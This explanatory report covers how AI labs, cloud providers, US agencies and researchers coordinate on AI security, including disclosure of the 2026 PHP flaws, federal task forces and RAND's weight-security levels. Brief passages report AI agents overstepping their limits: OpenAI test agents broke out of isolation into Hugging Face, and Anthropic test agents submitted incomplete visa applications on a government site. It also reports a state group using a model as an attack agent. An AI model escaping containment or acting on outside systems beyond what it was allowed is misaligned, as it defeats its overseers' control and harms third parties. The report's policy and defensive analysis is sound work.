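# How AI labs, cloud providers, government agencies and researchers work together on AI security

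## Who is involved in AI security, and what does each need from the others?

AI security covers three kinds of work: protecting AI systems from theft and attack, defending other computer systems against attacks made with AI, and keeping AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) within the limits people set. Companies that train AI models share this work with companies that rent out the computers, government agencies, universities, public research centres, and private firms that test systems. Some of them compete with each other, and many are each other's customers. *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, describes the US administration's approach to AI risk as heavily reliant on voluntary collaboration between companies and government.

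### The three parts of AI security

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. An intruder who reached the weights at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) could steal the product of months of training and run it without the lab's safeguards. State-backed groups have already stolen other secrets through intrusions. In Operation Aurora in 2009, according to CNAS, Chinese attackers stole intellectual property from Google and dozens of other technology companies. Distillation is a slower kind of theft in which a rival sends a model many queries and trains a competing model on the answers, without copying the weights.

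AI can be used to attack systems that have nothing to do with AI. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. Kertai and Castro report in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* that an attacker could crash any OpenBSD machine remotely just by connecting to it. Such a finding is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so it matters a great deal who has it first.

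Agents can also do damage without an attacker. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others, in July. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking skill and had supposedly isolated them. Kertai and Castro sort the risks into only two categories, attacks on AI systems and people's use of AI tools to attack other systems, and argue that Washington has neglected the second. The Hugging Face break-in fits neither well, because nobody had attacked OpenAI's system and nobody outside the company had used it to attack others.

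The parts of AI security overlap in practice. A thief who copies the weights of a model that is good at finding security flaws can use it to find them, and an agent with the same skill has a better chance of escaping its test environment.

### The parties and what each holds

Frontier labs know their models best and are usually the first to see what users do with them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model as an attack agent that did 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign. CNAS points out that Anthropic's own monitoring detected the campaign.

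Cloud providers, mainly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing at very large scale. Labs train and run many of their models on these companies' machines.

Four government agencies come up often. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US civilian cyber defence agency. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects classified systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the British government.

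Universities and public research centres can work for years on a question that no customer would pay for, and they can publish the answer. Private evaluators and consultancies work for clients. Some test a lab's models or investigate their behaviour, and others help banks or hospitals secure the AI systems they have bought. Calif, a small American company, tests what attacks new models can find and build. It belongs to a select group of companies, agencies and research organisations that receive advanced models before their release, according to DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites*.

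| Party | What it holds that the others lack | What it needs from them | What it risks by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | The weights, unreleased models, records of how people use and misuse the models | Computing, secret intelligence about attackers, outside checks on their own claims | Rivals learn their methods; regulators or plaintiffs use what they admit; each early copy of a model is one more copy to guard |
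| Cloud providers | The machines, and a view of traffic and accounts across very many customers | The lab's knowledge of what a model can do and what its misuse looks like | Customers' confidence that their data stays private |
| Government agencies | Secret intelligence and legal power | Access to models, and engineers who understand them | Exposure of how they gathered the intelligence; a warning that also alerts attackers |
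| Universities and public research centres | Freedom to choose their questions and publish, with no product to sell | Access to models and computing | Their independence, if access depends on a lab's goodwill; a published method that attackers can copy |
| Private evaluators and consultancies | Specialists in breaking into systems, and experience across many clients | Early access to models, and paying work | Clients' secrets; the next contract, if a finding is unwelcome |

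Some companies belong in more than one row. Google and Microsoft each provide cloud services and develop models, so a lab that reports a weakness to its cloud provider may be reporting it to a competitor. Google also owns Wiz, a security firm that looks for flaws in other companies' software, so Google belongs in three of the five rows.

The risks in the last column discouraged companies from reporting security weaknesses for years. According to CNAS, an American company that reported a weakness in its systems before 2015 risked exposing proprietary information to competitors, attracting antitrust scrutiny or facing a shareholder lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lowered those risks by protecting companies that share threat data. It is uncertain how far that protection covers AI-specific matters.

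### What they exchange

A *threat indicator* is a technical trace that others can use to recognise an attack, such as the internet address it comes from or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. For distillation, CNAS suggests sharing unusual query patterns and signs that many accounts are working together to extract answers.

Companies in one sector often share such indicators through an *information sharing and analysis centre*, or ISAC. WaterISAC, which serves water utilities, also relays official news. In July 2026 the US launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. Two days later WaterISAC circulated a notice, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), labelled TLP:CLEAR, which means recipients may share it with anyone. Sharing bodies do not always pass news on to the government. In May 2000 one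 in the financial sector knew of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the relevant agencies.

*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* means telling a software maker about a flaw privately so that it can prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo. Labs now find enough flaws in other people's software to need their own disclosure rules. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that either its staff or its AI agents find.

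*Red-teaming* is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points before a real attacker does. For AI models, this includes writing prompts to try to get past the model's safeguards. CISA treats AI red-teaming as part of ordinary software testing.

### Four forms of coordination

Any of these exchanges can be based on a contract, a voluntary agreement, a shared standard or channel, or a legal duty. In practice, these differ in what happens when a participant wants to leave.

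A party to a contract can leave on the terms it signed, but it loses the service, and if it breaks those terms it owes whatever they provide. IBM and Red Hat run a programme, Lightwell, that repairs open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse) for paying companies. In October 2026 they announced that they had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, which are ready-made code that programmers build into their products. Lightwell rewrites each fix to suit the older version that a customer still runs. The two companies did not name the libraries or say how severe the flaws were. Companies outside the programme have to wait for the public release, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), and a customer that gives up its contract would have to wait too.

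Either side can leave a voluntary agreement at any time. A lab that stopped giving CAISI its models to test would break no law, but it would lose goodwill in Washington and whatever the testers might have told it about its model. Industry's part in Gold Eagle is also voluntary, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates. Such agreements are quick to make because they threaten nobody, but for the same reason they offer little protection if a member's interests change.

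Organizations may not need to sign anything to use a shared standard or channel. Researchers and software makers report flaws through VINCE, a CISA platform, and Gold Eagle works inside that platform, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The whole industry also labels flaws with CVE numbers, so two teams can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw. Anyone can stop using a channel without penalty, but the more others keep using it, the more isolated those who leave become.

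A legal duty is the only form of cooperation that a party cannot choose to leave. The party can challenge the duty in court, lobby for its repeal or give up the activity that the law covers, but otherwise it must comply or face the consequences. These duties often cover fewer organizations than people expect. On 26 October 2026, CISA listed two flaws in the programming language PHP that attackers were actively exploiting, and set federal civilian agencies a binding deadline of 29 October to install the fixes. It only encouraged everyone else to do the same, as ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports. A bank could therefore ignore the notice without disobeying an order, though it would be running a risk.

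### The PHP flaws of 2026

PHP is strictly a language rather than a library, but like a library, it is shared code that websites depend on and somebody else maintains. Nearly 70 percent of websites use it, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026).

PHP limits how much memory a request may use. If a request reached the limit at a certain point, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, corrupting the server's memory. An attacker who controlled the corruption could run code on the server without a password. A related flaw let one request use memory that had belonged to an earlier one.

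The first signs dated from 2024, when the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, paid for a security audit of PHP by the French firm Quarkslab. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab had reported, a PHP developer noticed the memory fault. Nobody could find a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking the many extensions that other people had written for PHP. The security team's volunteers and contractors decided by consensus, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a "structural failure".

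Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026 under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme in which security engineers check findings before passing them to the software's maintainers. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack. Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol for the initial findings and an unreleased OpenAI model to exploit them, according to DT Next. The result therefore depended on access that only OpenAI could give. OpenAI's researchers reported the same root cause that day. Wiz found the problem separately, while one of its AI agents was checking whether a weakness in WordPress also affected Drupal, another system for building websites. Because two teams found the problem independently within weeks, a hostile team with a comparable model might have done so too, although Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* argues that nobody would ever have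 managed to exploit the flaws without AI.

The repair had to come from PHP's maintainers, who belong to none of the five kinds of party, because neither the lab nor the security firms could issue it. The maintainers' foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, its director told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. About 15 people worked on the problem for several weeks. Wiz's chief technology officer said that the rival companies cooperated on trust, without contracts, according to a summary of TIME's reporting in UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*. Companies that carry web traffic, such as Cloudflare, could prepare filters to block some attacks, though a filter leaves the flaw in place. Government agencies could warn the public with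 more authority than any company, but they could not write the patch. A university group could have analysed the fault but, like everyone else, would have had to delay publication.

The trust held until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. Chainguard, a security firm, broke the embargo, which Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* describes as an accident. According to *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, the firm's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but then told POLITICO that he had acted on evidence of attacks already under way, a claim others dispute. These accounts mention no contractual or legal penalty for him. The maintainers released the update a day early, and Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks before the announcement and millions after it.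 PHP's director said on 23 October that she had no evidence of successful attacks before disclosure or on repaired sites. Still, parts of Wikipedia and of the Finnish government's web pages went offline while their operators installed the update.

Many other operators had no official update to install. The maintainers no longer fix PHP 8.1 or older versions, and nearly 73 percent of installations were running unsupported versions. CISA advised the owners of unsupported systems to take them offline until they could upgrade.

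## Who is in charge inside the US government?

No single agency runs AI security for the US government. CISA could give civilian agencies a deadline to repair PHP, but it has no such power over the armed forces, the intelligence services or private companies. The NSA, the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the Commerce Department and the Justice Department handle other parts of the work. In June 2026 President Donald Trump divided new tasks among them in Executive Order 14409. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence," but he did not include CISA in the group.

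### How Executive Order 14409 divides the work

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot give them powers that Congress has withheld. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) does not change any agency's legal authority, so agencies must carry out their new tasks under existing powers.

| Agency | Legal basis of its role | Task under the order |
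|---|---|---|
| CISA | A 2018 law created it; a 2014 law on federal information security allows binding directives to civilian agencies | Issue such directives, and help local governments and infrastructure operators get defensive tools |
| NSA | A 1952 presidential memorandum created it; a 1990 directive gave its director responsibility for protecting national security systems | Decide which models count as covered frontier models |
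| Treasury | Its existing responsibility for the security of the financial sector | Form the clearinghouse for software flaws |
| National Cyber Director | The defence authorisation act for 2021 created this White House office | Advise the other agencies on most of their tasks |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department set it up without a law of its own | None by name |
| Justice Department | Federal criminal law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

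In June, CISA issued directive 26-04 under the order, requiring civilian agencies to install security fixes in order of risk. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA acted because AI is shortening the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on systems that lack it. Trump also told CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools. Where appropriate, these may include covered frontier models, which are models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold.

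The NSA's director decides which models pass that threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

Trump assigned the clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, to the Treasury without giving a reason in the order. Gold Eagle runs on CISA's VINCE platform, so the Treasury depends on an agency in another department for part of the service it had to set up.

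National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross advises on CISA's directives, the clearinghouse and the designation of models. His office coordinates policy but does not run the agencies that carry it out. The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department's only role is through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, whose office is one of several that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA must consult. A lab may therefore deal with CAISI under a voluntary testing agreement and with the NSA under a classified one, and the order does not specify how the two kinds of test relate to each other.

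The order provided no new money. Trump asked the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools that find flaws, and asked the federal personnel office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the arrangement as a partnership with innovators whom the government should not stifle. In keeping with that, the order rules out using its section on frontier models to require a licence for new models.

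### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, he said it would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure (such as banks, power companies and emergency services), consumers, and public interest and religious groups. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

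Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He took office in August and coordinates 18 intelligence organisations, including the NSA. From 2017 to 2021 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. According to the Hindustan Times, which relies on press reports, the charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal hiring. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles are members, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump megint lépett egy váratlan MI-ügyben* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who previously led Trump's AI policy,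 and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside advisers.

Each vice chair leads a committee. Michael's covers reporting and response, Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement and responsibility, according to Clayton's remarks to CNBC, reported in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton and Cairncross together run a working group on the White House Accord, the voluntary safety pledge that AI executives signed in September. Kupor's assignment is the odd one because his office manages the federal workforce and has no regular role in protecting power grids or water supplies, which is much of what CISA does.

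The Force must give Trump a report within 120 days. The charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, as well as biosecurity. The report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology will provide much of the research. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force asked the council to evaluate risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity and dual-use (civilian and military) applications, and in "model control and accountability". Clayton said that Sacks would lead the risk study. Sacks knows the subject and the companies, but he would be assessing risks that arose partly under policies he had shaped.

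The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement. Gold counts from the first official meeting on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which makes the deadline 12 February. In its account of the meeting, the White House described the group itself as established for 120 days, so the Force may formally cease to exist after it delivers its advice unless Trump extends it.

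Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. The administration says voluntary controls protect the public without giving up the United States' lead over China. Bessent called some AI leaders' warnings alarmist and said that people at the labs had to accept responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Clayton has said he expects the government's methods to develop through dialogue, and he cites the risk management practised by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. Unlike the Force, those two bodies have legal powers to examine and penalise firms.

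### Should labs have to report breaches?

The charter leaves open whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Michael's committee is working on a reporting system in the meantime. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders have already warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification. Yet the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

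Two days later, Clayton went further and said the Force was considering mandatory reporting. He cited as an example a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as telling developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

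Such a warning has limited effect without a rule behind it. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, but they can act only where a company has broken an existing law, and reporting an incident late may not break one. According to Infostart, the Force is meant to recommend improvements within existing powers. Yeni Safak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, adds that it will look at possible steps by Congress. A general duty to report incidents would probably need action by Congress.

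On 12 November Michael told the Force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Members also discussed how to let infrastructure operators report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. By mid-November the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

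Members of the Force met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX on 3 December to set deadlines under the Accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The White House did not release an interim version of the risk report alongside these deadlines, but it repeated a government assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The January deadline falls just before the Force's report is due, so the Force will have little time to judge whether the companies' controls work before it advises Trump on whether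 they are enough.

### The Justice Department's own task force

The Justice Department separately created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, which it announced on 5 November. The Associate Attorney General and an Associate Deputy Attorney General chair the task force, and its members include representatives of the FBI and the National Security Division.

An analysis in the National Law Review lists six functions for the task force. It organises the department's criminal and civil cases on AI, keeps separate offices from interfering with each other's work, and recommends which cases deserve priority. It serves as the department's contact with Clayton's Force. It also absorbs the work of an earlier AI task force, announced in January 2026, and coordinates civil lawsuits the department brings. It writes guidance for prosecutors, including how to judge a company's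 compliance measures, and advises on legislation.

When the task force asks, other parts of the department should notify it before they open an investigation into an AI matter, bring charges or settle. The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval. According to the analysis, notification could still slow investigations and would give defence lawyers another office to approach besides the local prosecutor. But notification also makes it less likely that two offices in the department will pursue the same company on conflicting theories.

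The Justice Department's criminal powers fit some AI incidents better than others. Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to pursue anyone who uses AI to enter a computer illegally, mainly under the laws on computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud. A criminal who directs an agent to break into a bank is easier to prosecute than a lab whose agent breaks out of a test. Federal computer crime law generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, and the lab may have intended only to run the test. Prosecutors would therefore find it hard to apply Clayton's statement that developers are responsible for what their products do. The statement may carry more weight in a civil case, where a court can consider whether the company took reasonable care.

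The Force plans to collect early warnings from labs, while another of its committees coordinates enforcement with the Justice Department and the FTC. Without a promise about how officials may use these warnings, a lab that reports early takes a legal risk that a competitor can avoid by staying silent, as long as nobody finds out.

### CISA's losses and its absence from the Force

CISA's staff fell from about 3,400 people to about 2,400 in 2025. The administration also asked Congress to cut the agency's fiscal 2026 funding by nearly $500 million. Order 14409 then gave CISA more work: writing directives, distributing tools, and taking part in both the clearinghouse and the framework for frontier models.

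The day after Trump announced the Force, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in it. The administration could point out that the Force is a temporary group that advises the president, that CISA keeps all its tasks under the June order, and that the agencies the Force will consult include CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security. But the Force is trying to persuade banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, and CISA already works with organisations like these. If the Force designs a reporting system without CISA, operators could have to send the same report to one more place. CISA would also be the agency most likely to run the system after the 120 days, with fewer staff than it had before the order.

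### Four bills in the House

In November 2026, House Republicans introduced four bills that would strengthen CISA's position. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House homeland security committee, said the bills support the administration's work on AI security, and ExecutiveGov describes what each would do:

- The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to establish the causes of major incidents. The board could open an investigation only by majority vote. It could not make or enforce rules, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings.
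- The AI INSIGHT Act deals with AI agents on civilian agencies' networks. CISA would help agencies find the agents they have, give each only the permissions it needs, monitor its behaviour and stop it if something goes wrong.
- The SECURE IT Act would write into law the department's existing role, carried out through CISA, as the lead agency for the information technology sector.
- The BRIDGE AI Act would let CISA run a pilot programme to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, federally funded research centres, universities and companies.

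The investigations board comes closest to answering lawyers' objection to early reporting, because its findings would not expose a company to liability. Like air crash investigators, it would look for causes and leave blame to others. If it could only make recommendations, it would still depend on companies to act on its findings. The hiring pilot could ease CISA's shortage of specialists, but it would not by itself replace about a thousand people.

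Any of the bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so the Republican sponsors would lose their influence over the schedule. One of the four bills, the ROOT CAUSE Act, has a Democratic co-sponsor, Ritchie Torres of New York.

### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

The government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a lead agency that helps the sector's companies prepare for attacks and failures. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, proposed making AI another sector, led by CISA. The proposed sector would include frontier models and their weights, the systems used to evaluate them, data centres and chips, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026).

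Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that a few models now support services in many other sectors, so one attack could cause failures in several of them. Attacks can also be physical, as when Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres. Maksimov prefers CISA because its mission is set by law, it already manages eight sectors, and it is used to problems that cross industries. Designation can bring help during incidents, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often for free. A frontier lab can buy its own software, so it would probably value the intelligence most. Smaller companies that run AI data centres might value the software and the help during incidents.

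Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, agrees that frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, but he told Johnson that they could be covered by an existing sector such as information technology. The space and cloud computing industries have also asked for their own sectors. Hayden also expects agencies to fight over who would lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have gained influence under Trump. CISA's reduced staff is another practical objection, because designation changes how agencies rank their work and a seventeenth sector would compete with the other sixteen for the remaining staff.

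Using the information technology sector would avoid much of that fight, because CISA already leads it, and the SECURE IT Act would write that role into law. Either route could also affect whether labs have to report breaches. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to write rules requiring certain companies in the critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents. A lab covered by those rules would report to CISA, which has no seat on the Force now designing a reporting system for labs.

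## What do cloud providers control?

A lab that rents computers from a cloud provider gives that provider physical control of the machines that hold its model weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hire the guards at their data centres and decide which technicians may open a server. They have also invested in labs and sell the labs' models to other customers, including federal agencies.

### Shared responsibility

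Cloud contracts usually divide security between the provider and the customer under a *shared-responsibility model*. The provider secures the building, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer secures whatever it puts on the machines. If a lab leaves a storage folder open to the public, the lab is responsible, even though the folder is on Amazon's disks.

| | Provider's part | Lab's part |
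|---|---|---|
| Building | Guards, locks, cameras and power | Reads the provider's audit reports and negotiates stricter terms if it needs them |
| Hardware | Buys, installs, repairs and destroys servers and chips | Chooses the type of machine and its settings |
| Keys | Runs the tamper-resistant devices that hold encryption keys | Decides which people and programs may use the keys |
| Weights | Keeps other customers out of the lab's storage and memory | Decides where copies exist and who can read them |
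| Logs | Records activity on its equipment and offers each customer records of its own account | Turns those records on, keeps them and reads them |

A lab normally encrypts its stored weights. To load them, its program sends a decryption request to the provider's key service, which checks the request against the lab's rules. A thief who takes the disk cannot read the weights, but an intruder who takes over an authorised account can make the same request as the lab's program. Some labs may prefer to keep the master key outside the provider's system so that the provider cannot decrypt stored weights alone, but then the models cannot start if the lab's own key system fails.

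Chips have to work on decrypted data, so encrypting the disk does not protect a model while it is running. *Confidential computing* reduces this exposure by isolating part of a machine's memory from the host's administrators. It also lets the lab verify which code the machine is running before releasing the decryption key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that current chips do this imperfectly. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the isolation depends on the server's main processor, and AI chip makers do not plan for physical attacks. The host's technicians have physical access to the server, so the lab still has to trust the host.

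The division of responsibility changes when the provider also sells the model. In its 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models, Amazon told customers that the models' developers could not see customers' prompts or enter the accounts where the models ran. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that Amazon has to watch for misuse, because a lab cannot monitor Bedrock customers the way Anthropic monitored its own users when it caught the Chinese espionage group.

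A cloud provider cannot protect copies of a model's weights that leave its data centres. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to confine them to data centres.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues devised the most widely used scale for this kind of security in a 2024 report for RAND, a US research organisation. They identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and estimated which attackers could manage each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each security level (SL) describes which attackers a system should be able to stop. RAND wrote the levels for labs, but when a lab rents machines, the host has to do some of the work.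 The last two columns give examples of how the lab and the host might divide it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Work for the lab | Work for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 | Prompt updates and sensible passwords | Ordinary locks and separation of customers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, with up to $10,000 | Stronger logins, encryption and monitoring | Regular outside audits |
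| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders, with up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, and few people who can reach them | Strict limits on its own technicians |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups, with up to $10 million | Unlocking the weights only for approved code on approved machines | Chips that isolate the weights, and checks for tampering before installation |
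| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | An isolated network and intensive vetting of staff | Purpose-built secure buildings |

The SL5 draft sets out the changes a data centre would need to reach the top level. A non-profit task force wrote it with help from security engineers at labs and data-centre companies. Under the draft, the weights stay in an enclave, a small group of machines inside one building that run only code the lab has tested and signed. The building follows US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding to block stray radio signals that could reveal data. Encrypted links between sites pass through devices from two suppliers, in case one has a hidden flaw.

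A physical limit on outgoing data protects a model's weights even if every other defense fails. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two trillion bytes. A thief would need about 23 days to copy it over a connection that carries only a million bytes a second, even if nothing else used the connection. Ordinary answers are short text and fit within the limit easily. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the same limit could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data.

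The task force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Providers would have to start early because they cannot add the buildings and chips it requires at short notice. The task force also doubts that private employers can vet staff well enough without the government's help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

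Labs appear to be well short of it. The newest assessment, a mid-2026 newsletter article called *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3, though this is an outside judgement rather than an audit. If it is right, a lab could probably stop a crime syndicate but not a determined state. Even SL3 may be too high. The article describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Using a model is less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders, and a contractor with a working login is close to being one. Anthropic also told investors that spies might get jobs at the company under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

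METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, and lists protecting model weights as a common element of their policies. Microsoft and Amazon wrote their policies as model developers, so a lab that rents their machines would be wise to put the protections it needs into its contract.

Even if a lab protected its weights perfectly, its methods would still be exposed. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to attack them and proposes a separate set of five levels. A cloud provider can do little about most of these leaks.

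### Investments, computing and sales

After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.7 percent of the lab and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and Google about $23 billion by October. Both companies hold non-voting Class N shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as mainly for strategic business partners. The co-founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust chooses most of the board.

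Computing contracts probably give the providers more influence than their shares in AI labs do. Anthropic has committed to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient.

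The three companies also sell Claude, Anthropic's model, to their own customers. They bill the customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11 percent in 2023. Through these sales, the providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic has warned that the providers could favour their own models.

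Customers can reach the same model by different routes. When Amazon announced a larger investment in Anthropic in April 2026, it said customers could use Anthropic's own platform through their Amazon accounts, as well as Claude on Bedrock. They can keep their existing Amazon access controls and monitoring, so a bank's security team, for example, does not have to build a second set for Claude.

OpenAI depended mainly on Microsoft for years, but it now has more choice. OpenAI (2026) still calls Microsoft its primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot or will not support them. But since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to sell all its products through any cloud. It already had contracts with Amazon and Google before that change, according to Foley (2026), *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Microsoft keeps a licence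 to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, according to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*. Such a licence gives a second company lawful access to technology that OpenAI has to protect.

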